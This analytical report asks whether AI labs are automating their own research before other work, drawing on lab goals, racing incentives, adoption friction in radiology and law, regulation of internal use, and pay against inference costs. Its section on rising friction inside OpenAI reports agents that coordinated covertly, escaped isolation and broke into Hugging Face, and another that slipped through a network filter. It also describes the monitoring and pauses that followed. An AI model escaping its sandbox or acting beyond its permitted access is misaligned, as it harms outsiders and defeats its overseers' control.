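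Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed the formula, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15× to 1.3× in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic's assessment had also risen during the year. In April, Anthropic put the effect of AI "well short" of a doubling. In August, it said publicly that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026). It also said it had become less sure because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements.

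The private version of the August report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2×, though the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97× from one of the indicators in the private report. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI R&D by mid-July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

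Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR warns that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it.

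METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. This is some evidence that human code review will not soon cancel out the gains from faster coding. But the published evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, so it is weaker for the open-ended research that agents did badly on in controlled tests.

### Evidence that automation has begun, but not that it comes first

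Company records, staff estimates and METR's assessment all have serious but different flaws. For example, wordy code can inflate Anthropic's line counts but not its models' benchmark scores. All of these results together are hard to explain unless AI already does a substantial part of AI R&D, even if the speed-up is much smaller than staff believe.

To show that AI R&D is ahead of other work, someone would have to measure other work in the same way. Anthropic could ask Claude to rate the tasks of its accountants, recruiters and lawyers on the same scale from 0 to 5. If AI led 10% of that work in August, compared with 26% of research, that would support the claim that research is being automated first, while a figure of 40% would put research behind. The companies have more reason to measure research, because they want to know how close they are to automating it and because faster AI progress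 is one of the risks they monitor.

OpenAI reports that use of coding agents is growing faster among its researchers than among its other teams. But its research organisation includes people who build infrastructure and manage projects, and people who write and test code will naturally use coding agents more than people who negotiate contracts. High use shows that researchers find the agents helpful, but it doesn't measure how much of the job is left for people.

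AI has taken over much of ordinary programming too. Alphabet reports that AI generates half of new code at Google, where many programmers work on products such as search and maps. The open-source developers METR studied didn't work at frontier labs, yet many no longer wanted to work without AI. In coding, at least, AI researchers may be ahead of other programmers mainly because they get new models earlier and use them more heavily.

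## What the companies say they want and what pays them

AI companies have been fairly open about wanting to automate their own research, and OpenAI has set dates. In autumn 2025 it said it would have an automated research intern by September 2026. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that OpenAI calls this goal its "North Star" and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center".

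On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live (2026) points out that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result. The definition also includes no minimum success rate. A month later, OpenAI's agents still completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, which may be enough for an intern but is far from enough to do a researcher's job.

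The second goal, an automated researcher, is harder. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI wants it to work under human supervision, so meeting the goal wouldn't necessarily mean full automation.

Anthropic writes that it is "delegating a growing share of AI development" to AI. It describes recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system builds its own successor, as a possible result of this trend rather than a target. Its leaders have instead made forecasts, as has Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, cites Hassabis's forecast. Glenn Lockwood quotes one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)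 reports Clark's forecast, and Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports Pachocki's.

| Who | When | What they expect | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2025 | An automated AI researcher | "A few years away" |
| Amodei, Anthropic | January 2026 | One generation of AI builds the next by itself | Possibly within 1–2 years |
| Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | A model fully trains its successor (over 60% likely) | End of 2028 |
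| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Pachocki, OpenAI | November 2026 | AI-driven research brings breakthroughs in training | Possibly 2027 |

Only OpenAI's row contains a company goal. A forecast is weaker evidence of what a company is trying to do, since people also forecast things they would rather prevent. Some people have gone further than setting goals or making forecasts and have founded start-ups, including Recursive Superintelligence and Mirendil, to automate AI research.

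### Why each lab wants to go first

The strategic case for automating AI research before other work goes like this:

1. Agents that are good at research help a lab finish its next model sooner.
2. The next model is better at research, so it speeds up the one after that.
3. A small lead in automating research can therefore grow into a large lead in ability.
4. Every lab expects its rivals to see this too, so none of them wants to wait.

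Aschenbrenner argued in *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) that "We don't need to automate everything—just AI research." Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, says that OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement (RSI) because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. An agent that is good at law helps a lab sell to lawyers, but one that is good at AI research could improve everything the lab sells.

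The third step is only partly right. Suppose the pace of a lab's progress depends only on how good its current model is, and lab B follows the same path as lab A three months later. B then stays three months behind however much both labs speed up, but the gap in ability grows. When both labs improve by 1 unit a month, A is 3 units ahead, and at 4 units a month, A is 12 units ahead. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, a three-month lead now means as large a gap in ability as a six-month lead used to.

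For the lead in time to grow as well, A would need something that B couldn't get three months later, such as more chips bought with A's extra revenue. B could also shorten the gap by hiring A's staff or working out A's methods. So far no company seems to have pulled far ahead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

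The fourth step resembles a well-known problem in game theory, as the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. With made-up numbers, the value to one lab might be:

| | Rival holds back | Rival goes ahead |
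|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Lab goes ahead | 4 | 2 |

Going ahead is worth more in both columns, so both labs go ahead and get 2 each, when they could have had 3.

Anthropic describes its own preferences differently. It expects it would slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. If so, it prefers shared restraint to being alone in front, and the 3 and the 4 should swap places. A lab with those preferences would hold back as long as it was sure its rivals were doing so too. Checking this would be the main obstacle, and a large one. Anthropic notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that continued in secret could inherit the lead. It also thinks pausing alone would achieve much less, because it would mostly change which company was in front.

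Labs that can't check on each other have a strong reason to automate research early. A lab may invest in automation simply because it would lose its customers if everyone else automated first, even if automation makes none of the labs richer.

### Automated safety research

The companies also have a safety argument for automating AI research early. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher, and that more capable and better-aligned systems could help defend critical infrastructure. Pachocki thinks people are unlikely to develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training soon, at least without help from more powerful AI. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI.

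Kahn calls this circular, because the answer to the dangers of powerful AI is more powerful AI. He also sees a tension with Pachocki's hope that labs will slow down. The two positions are compatible if a lab can have its automated researchers work mainly on alignment and hold back on capabilities. But alignment progress is harder to measure, so the same agents will probably speed up capabilities more. Pachocki writes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others, and OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to get to recursive self-improvement safely.

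In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes another version of the argument, which is that a company can get others to copy its safety practices by showing that they work and attract good staff. He thinks this works better when the company is ahead, but acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

These motives give companies a reason to automate research before other work, even if automating the other work would bring in more money. For example, a company might build automated researchers before automated accountants because it believes it needs the researchers to make later models safe.

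### The larger market

In an article for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett point out that the United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They therefore think that most of the paying customers for an AI system that could do any kind of work would be outside research.

Erdil and Barnett also argue that formal research contributes less to the economy than people assume. From 1988 to 2022, US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to private R&D and another 0.2 to public R&D, which together make up roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from workers having more equipment and other capital, and the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. A company also keeps only part of the value of its research, since much of the benefit goes to its customers and competitors.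 They conclude that AI companies will make more money from agents that can use a browser and office software than from brilliant reasoners that help biologists.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that before its stock market debut Anthropic was advertising a total addressable market of $30 trillion, meaning all the spending that its products might one day compete for. Erdil and Barnett put all private R&D in the United States at about $1 trillion a year, so Anthropic could only approach $30 trillion if its products did ordinary work. Its securities filing in November 2026 reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter. It earned this by selling AI to customers, who don't pay it to automate its own work.

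However, this argument is mostly about research as something to sell. A lab doesn't need a market for AI research if the research gives it better products for the larger market. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much time it saves. Suppose a lab would need 36 months to build a really good office agent. It could instead spend 12 months automating its own research and then do the same 36 months of work faster. If the work goes twice as fast, the lab finishes after 12 + 36/2 = 30 months, six months early. If it goes 1.5 times as fast, both plans take 36 months. If it goes only 1.3 times as fast, automating research first takes about 40 months, and the lab would do better to start on the office agent straight away.

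METR's range for Anthropic includes speed-ups above and below 1.5×, so the detour could be a good or a bad investment. The calculation also understates the detour's value, because faster research would help with every later product. Erdil and Barnett would reply that a shortage of computing power for experiments will keep the speed-up small.

Their point that a company keeps little of the benefit also applies to AI labs, but it conflicts with the racing argument. If rivals can copy improvements within months, the lab that made them keeps only a small part of their value, and a lead is worth less. A lead is worth a lot if rivals can't copy them, but then the lab also keeps most of the value of its research. People who think labs have a huge incentive to race should therefore expect copying to be slow. The small gaps between American labs suggest that it is fairly quick, which makes fear of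 falling behind the better explanation for the race.

### Two aims or one

In coding, the companies don't have to choose between automating research and improving ordinary products, because the agents they sell to other businesses, such as Codex and Claude Code, also write code in their own labs. Skills such as operating ordinary software or working for days without losing track are useful in both research and office work. If automating research took a great deal away from product work, we could learn a lot from the companies' choices about which work is likely to be automated first.

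Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but doesn't prioritise this, because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. This is better evidence of the company's priorities than a slogan, because OpenAI is giving something up. But mathematicians are a tiny market, so it isn't giving up much revenue. Neglecting a product for accountants or sales teams would be stronger evidence, but the labs are buying simulated business software to train agents for those customers.

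AI companies also have to choose between using computing power themselves and selling it. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI's own cost is presumably lower, but when chips are scarce, it could sell some of that computing power instead. The company evidently thinks its researchers' agents are worth a lot.

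OpenAI lists three priorities: building an automated AI researcher while keeping people involved, delivering scientific progress and economic growth, and giving everyone a personal AI. Pachocki calls the first by far the most urgent, but the other two require AI that is useful in ordinary life and work. On the whole, automating research and building AI for everyday use support each other more than they compete. The size of the office market and the labs' enthusiasm for automated research are therefore both weak evidence about which kind of work they will automate first.

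### The calls to slow down

In 2026, many of the people doing the automating began to ask for limits on it. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among them, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would require, but they didn't ask for an immediate pause. Their reason was the racing argument that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as the letter puts it in the text reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

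Pachocki's essay followed in September. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until labs had common safety standards. He also stressed that OpenAI's focus on RSI didn't mean he thought a great acceleration was the right choice for the research community as a whole. So OpenAI's head of research is pursuing a goal partly because others are, which is how people in a prisoner's dilemma behave.

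At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law for frontier labs. He thinks halting AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. These include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Lotz reports that Anthropic will try a shorter wait on its own. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

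On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a way to keep building smarter AI while people stay in charge. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest using perplexity as the measure, which is *e* raised to the power of a model's average loss on text. A model with a loss of 0.7 has a perplexity of about 2, so its predictions are about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check on the labs or what would happen to one that broke the rules.

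Of these ideas, Amodei's waiting period is the most relevant to the order of automation, because it would apply to AI research and not to other work. If a lab trained a much stronger model every 180 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capabilities research for 8% of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would do so for a third to a half of it. During a long wait, an accountant might be able to use a model that AI researchers couldn't yet use for capabilities research, whereas AI researchers now usually get new models first. But even the longer wait would delay each step by only months, and researchers would still have the previous model. It could reverse the order only if AI research would otherwise be automated only a few months before other work. A limit on overall ability, such as Altman and Brockman's, would hold back AI for both accountants and researchers.

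### How much a stated goal is worth

Some critics think the companies' statements are mostly marketing. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public when it wrote in June about the prospect of AI that builds itself. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the company's call for a slowdown was genuine, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern may be real but points out that his company was winning the race at the time. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its models will soon be able to do the work of its best engineers.

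This is a good reason to distrust the dates and the more flattering descriptions of progress, but a weaker reason to doubt that the companies are trying to automate AI research. They pay for a lot of agent time in their own labs, and METR found signs of acceleration when it examined Anthropic from the inside. There is also some action behind the calls to slow down, since both Anthropic and OpenAI report delaying work on their own strongest models.

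In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI still aims to build such a researcher, but it ended that commitment of staff and computing power when it dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had left.

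In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Judging by the shares of AI-written code that Anthropic and Google reported in 2026, he was right that the share would rise but expected it to reach 90% too soon, at least for the industry as a whole. OpenAI met its intern deadline, but under a definition so loose that the deadline would have been hard to miss.

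A lab's stated goal is decent evidence of what it will attempt but poor evidence of when it will succeed. The March 2028 deadline for an automated researcher will be a better test than the intern goal was, because a researcher has to choose good questions, and agents have so far shown little sign of being able to do that.

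## Adoption inside AI companies and in regulated professions

When a model can do a job, adoption friction is whatever delays its use, such as licensing law, liability, privacy rules, purchasing procedures or habit. AI labs have unusually little of it. Anthropic's researchers were working with Mythos Preview in March 2026, and the first outside organisations got it in April.

Staff can also use a model in ways that customers can't. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that labs often use versions without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and may let these versions change experimental code or start training runs. When an agent makes a mistake, the lab usually loses only some computing time. It can then fix the model as well as the mistake, because it is both developer and customer.

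These advantages apply to every department of a lab. OpenAI reports using AI in "practically all parts of the company", including non-technical teams, in a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues. An accountant at OpenAI therefore faces little more friction in adopting AI than a researcher there. Low friction in labs favours the automation of AI R&D over other work mainly because most frontier AI research happens inside labs, while nearly all accounting happens elsewhere.

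### Radiology

Radiologists, who interpret X-rays and other scans, once looked like early candidates for automation because their images are digital and researchers can check a model's answers against confirmed diagnoses. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. Quartz's *Will Nvidia kill the radiology stars* quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

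A year later, researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists and could classify a scan in under a second. By September 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models, about three quarters of all medical AI devices, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

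The ten years in Hinton's prediction have now passed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10% in that time. Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from the year before. Of the 7,469 radiology jobs advertised in May 2026, one in five had been open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology employment will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Hinton has since said that he was talking only about image analysis.

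Approval rules cause some of the delay. If a doctor still reads the scan and signs the report, the developer only has to show that its software matches tools already on the market. Software that works without a doctor must also reliably refuse any scan it can't handle. IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes, is one of the few products cleared to work alone. It may examine only adults who haven't already been diagnosed with this damage, and must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are poor. A developer that retrains an approved model needs a new approval, so hospitals tend to get models well behind the best ones.

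Insurance and payment rules add to the delay. Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of US malpractice payouts, and insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed. IDx-DR's maker addresses this by promising to pay for damage its software's errors cause. Medicare and Medicaid, the big public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital that left this to software would lose that income however accurate the software was.

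Payment rules can also speed up adoption. The FDA approved software for spotting breast cancer on mammograms in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 radiologists were using it for about 74% of US mammograms. But researchers who analysed 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. Payment still seems to matter a great deal. Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026) describes an industry report's finding that reimbursement determines which imaging tools come into wide use.

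Radiology doesn't isolate the effect of friction on adoption, however, because the models were also worse than their benchmark scores suggested. Most detect one condition in one type of image. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that didn't supply the training data. One radiologist told Works in Progress about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

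Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, it took up 36% of radiologists' time. By Amdahl's law, a radiologist with that schedule would work only 1.56 times as fast (1/0.64) if reading took no time. The study included radiologists who teach or perform procedures, so those who mostly read scans could gain more.

Radiologists' employment and pay can rise even if AI makes them more productive, because demand for scans can grow as they get faster. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists became 98% more productive with CT scans within a year. Hospitals across North America were making the same change, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. The rarity of software that reads scans without a doctor is therefore better evidence of slow automation than the number of radiologists.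 By one estimate, only 48% of radiologists were using AI in 2024.

### Law

Every US state allows only licensed lawyers to practise law, although states define legal practice differently. A lawyer may have software draft a contract and then check it herself, but a company that sells the same software's legal advice directly to the public may be breaking the law. Lawmakers can change these rules quickly. In 1999 a federal court in Texas ruled that selling a program called Quicken Family Lawyer amounted to practising law without a licence. Within months the state legislature exempted such software, provided it carried a clear disclaimer.

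In May 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. The firm's solicitors remain responsible for everything the AI system produces. The regulator noted that the system can't propose relevant case law, because language models are especially likely to make mistakes in that task.

Courts have punished lawyers for this kind of error. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama concluded that fines weren't enough of a deterrent, so she removed three lawyers from a case for citing invented decisions, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar.

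Lawyers can avoid such sanctions by checking every citation, but this reduces the time AI saves. If AI cuts the drafting of a brief from ten hours to one and checking takes three, the lawyer saves six hours instead of nine. Lawyers who charge by the hour may not want to save that time. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that they may bill only for time they actually spend, so a faster brief brings in less money unless the firm changes how it charges.

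Even so, OpenAI reports that business use of Codex has grown fastest in legal work. Licensing rules mostly determine who must answer for the work, and leave lawyers fairly free to choose how they draft it. The rules are therefore a much stronger barrier to automating the whole job than to automating individual tasks. Similarly, a radiologist may use any number of approved tools as long as she does the final reading.

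### Which industries use AI most

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI to produce goods or services. In August 2025, about 10% did. In the information sector, which includes software companies as well as publishers and broadcasters, the share was about a quarter, roughly ten times the share among hotels and restaurants. But the survey counts a company with one chatbot the same as a company whose agents write most of its code, so it is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

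Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved. In its January 2026 report, computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of conversations in the Claude app and nearly half of the traffic from customers who connect their own software to Claude. Only about 3% of US workers have computer or mathematical jobs. Claude is especially popular with programmers, so the index probably overstates their share of all AI use.

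Both sources put software work well ahead of most other work, but neither separates AI companies from other software companies. The evidence that frontier labs are even further ahead comes mainly from the labs themselves.

### Other jobs with little friction

Translation, marketing and customer support don't usually require a licence either. A manufacturer can publish a machine-translated manual immediately if it is willing to risk a few mistakes. Companies are liable for what their chatbots tell customers, but the sums are usually small. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had misinformed him about a discount.

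Meta has nearly all the advantages in automating content moderation that an AI lab has in automating its own work. It develops the software, uses it on its own sites and needs nobody's permission to replace a moderator's decision with a program's. According to Works in Progress, machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram.

If friction in adoption were all that mattered, we would expect other lightly regulated jobs, such as translation, to be automated about as early as AI R&D. Light regulation is therefore a good reason to expect AI research to be automated before radiology, but not before translation. The main advantage AI labs have over employers in other lightly regulated fields is that their staff get new models some weeks or months earlier.

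### Rising friction inside OpenAI

Early access has become harder to provide safely. In July 2026 OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents on cybersecurity tests and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mistakes in a lab can therefore harm outsiders as well as waste the lab's computing time.

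OpenAI responded with a series of restrictions, and a second incident in September led to more:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Shut down the service that provides containers (isolated spaces for running code) for training, then restored it with restrictions |
| July to August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Limited its Astra model to higher-security research environments |
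| 20 September | Stopped a training run after an agent got onto the internet, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models |
| 1 October | Resumed, with no internet access during frontier training |

The two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company also expanded its automated monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers, so a lab with a fixed number of chips can do about 17% less of that work (1 − 1/1.2). If the monitoring raises a top-priority alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

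In the September incident, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and accessed a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Training restarted on 1 October, but KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that outside evaluators later found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system.

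The two pauses together took up about 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October. But other research continued, and OpenAI's figures suggest that its researchers adapted quickly. In the week after the company restricted Astra, the number of GPUs working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number working on other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that total use fell by only about 2%. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August.

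The restrictions therefore reduced OpenAI's access to its best model more than they reduced its research time. But the best model matters most for automation, and restrictions are likely to hinder work more as models improve. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, even if the company never plans to release it. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had separate safeguards for research, staff use and release by November 2026, and it now reviews a model before staff may use it. Hospitals and law firms don't yet face these restrictions, because they get only models that have already passed the reviews.

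Even so, these delays have lasted weeks, while radiology software has been waiting for years to work without a doctor.

### Human review of code

Labs also lose time when people have to check what agents produce. If an engineer used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code, reviewing eight times as much at the same pace would take her whole working day. She would have to read less carefully, leave some of the checking to AI or let changes wait. Anthropic, where Claude already checks every change, expects that once AI writes code as well as its staff do, they will stop writing code and only review it.

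Unlike a radiology department, an AI lab can change its own review rules. If Anthropic decides that Claude's review is good enough for low-risk changes, it can stop asking people to read them. A hospital that trusts its software just as much still needs a physician's final reading to get paid by Medicare. Human review can therefore slow a lab down a lot, but only while the lab thinks the review is worth the delay.

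### Laws on internal use

Most AI law applies when a company offers a model to outsiders. Kwon and Casper compared how three sets of rules and one proposed US law treated internal use as of January 2026:

| Rules | Coverage of internal use | What a developer must do | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Probably covered when a company puts a system into service for its own use | Assess serious risks throughout the model's life and report serious incidents | The developer judges which changes call for a new assessment |
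| California's SB 53 | Covered | Send quarterly confidential risk summaries and report incidents within 15 days | No definition of "extensive" internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Covered | Register, send similar summaries and report incidents within 72 hours | The same missing definition |
| Proposed federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Partly covered | Hand over code, training data and model weights on request | No way to enforce this unless the model leaves the company |

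The EU's rules exempt systems built and used solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption shouldn't cover a lab's automated researchers, because speeding up the development of commercial models is product work.

The two state laws require a large developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines the word, so it is unclear whether a hundred researchers using a model every day would count. Internal models also change constantly. A lab could assess a model in January, train it further every day in February and have a much more capable system by March, without making any single change it considers big enough to report.

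Regulators have little chance of noticing this on their own. Users, outside researchers and journalists look for problems in a released model, but only the lab's staff can do so for an internal one. Drug companies must give the FDA detailed plans before they test a drug on people, and US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. California, by contrast, receives summaries of a lab's risk assessments and has no independent way to check them. Chan and colleagues argue that current reporting rules either cover the internal use of AI for research poorly or don't specify what labs should measure.

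None of the rules in the table requires a lab to get a regulator's approval before its staff use a new model. The long delays of 2026 came from OpenAI's own decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with the EU's rules, acknowledges that the company's internal practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires. A company can drop such practices if a rival pulls ahead, so they are a much less dependable source of delay than a licensing law.

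## Researcher pay and the price of computing

Even where the law allows it, a company will give a job to an AI system only if the work is worth what the system costs to run. Suppose an AI system that can do any desk job as well as a person costs $2,000 a day in computing. Replacing an employee who costs $4,000 a day would save the company money, but replacing one who costs $300 a day would lose it money. AI research could therefore be automated first because researchers are highly paid, even if the same system could do other desk jobs too.

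This applies only while the AI worker's price is between the two wages. At $5,000 a day it is too expensive to replace either person, and at $200 a day it is cheap enough to replace both.

### What AI researchers earn

American employers who sponsor skilled foreign workers for H-1B visas have to report the salaries to the Department of Labor. Ellis' *Anthropic, PBC H1B Salaries* (2026) lists Anthropic's for 2025:

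| Job | Median base salary | Highest base salary |
|---|---|---|
| Member of technical staff | $315,000 | $600,000 |
| Research engineer | $215,000 | $690,000 |
| Finance and strategy | $152,535 | $230,000 |
| Recruiter | $113,000 | $170,000 |

These salaries exclude bonuses and stock, which can be worth more than the salary. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) assumes that salary makes up 40% of total pay at AI labs. On that assumption, the median member of technical staff at Anthropic would get about $790,000 a year in total.

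Anthropic's securities filing gives a higher average. The company spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per person per month (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*). That is $1.28 million a year, averaged over about 5,300 people, including recruiters and accountants. Most of it is presumably stock, since the average is four times the median base salary of technical staff. A few very large awards could also pull the average well above what a typical employee gets.

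In base salary alone, AI researchers earn only modestly more than other programmers. Nguyen (2025), in *What top US tech firms pay their employees*, cites an estimate that software engineers at lesser-known start-ups worth over $1 billion commonly earn around $250,000.

The widely reported pay packages are far from typical. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year. Two of Anthropic's visa filings list base salaries of $1.12 million and $1.38 million, but Shopifreaks' *Anthropic is quietly minting millionaires* (2026) notes that the job title, member of technical staff, doesn't show whether the employees are researchers or executives.

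Competition for staff has pushed pay up. After Meta recruited some of its researchers, OpenAI signalled that it would pay some employees more. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* that OpenAI had also told investors its stock-based compensation had risen more than fivefold in a year. Business Today (2026) reports that in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, Anthropic's certified visa applications rose from 10 a year earlier to 59 and OpenAI's from 20 to 63, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft cut theirs. The government was then trying to charge $100,000 per visa, which a recruiter quoted in TerraTern's *H-1B Filings Rise at OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia Guide 2026* (2026) called "a rounding error against the cost of not landing the right researcher". A judge later struck down the fee.

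Labs presumably pay the most for good judgement about what to try, which is where agents are weakest. Labs therefore have the strongest financial reason to automate work that AI can't yet do.

### A day of inference and a day of pay

At an illustrative $1 million a year, a researcher costs her company about $4,350 for each of 230 working days. In mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the API prices customers pay, and OpenAI reports more than $7,000 a day at the 90th percentile. The table compares both amounts with the cost of workers at different levels of pay, including the average US radiologist's $571,000.

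| Yearly cost of the worker | Cost per working day | $600 as a share of it | $7,000 as a share of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $261 | 230% | 2,683% |
| $250,000 | $1,087 | 55% | 644% |
| $571,000 | $2,483 | 24% | 282% |
| $1,000,000 | $4,348 | 14% | 161% |

If a worker's output is worth what she costs, these percentages are also the productivity gains needed to break even. Spending $600 a day on agents for the $1 million researcher pays off if they make her at least 14% more productive, while the $60,000 worker would have to produce 3.3 times as much as before. At $7,000 a day, even the researcher would have to produce 2.6 times as much. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported would be enough, but Redwood Research's guess of about 1.55 times would not.

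The comparison assumes that automating either job takes the same amount of inference. Agents doing bookkeeping might need only a tenth as much. They would then cost $60 a day, or 23% of a $60,000 salary, which is not very different from the researcher's 14%. High pay favours automating research only if research doesn't also need proportionally more computing.

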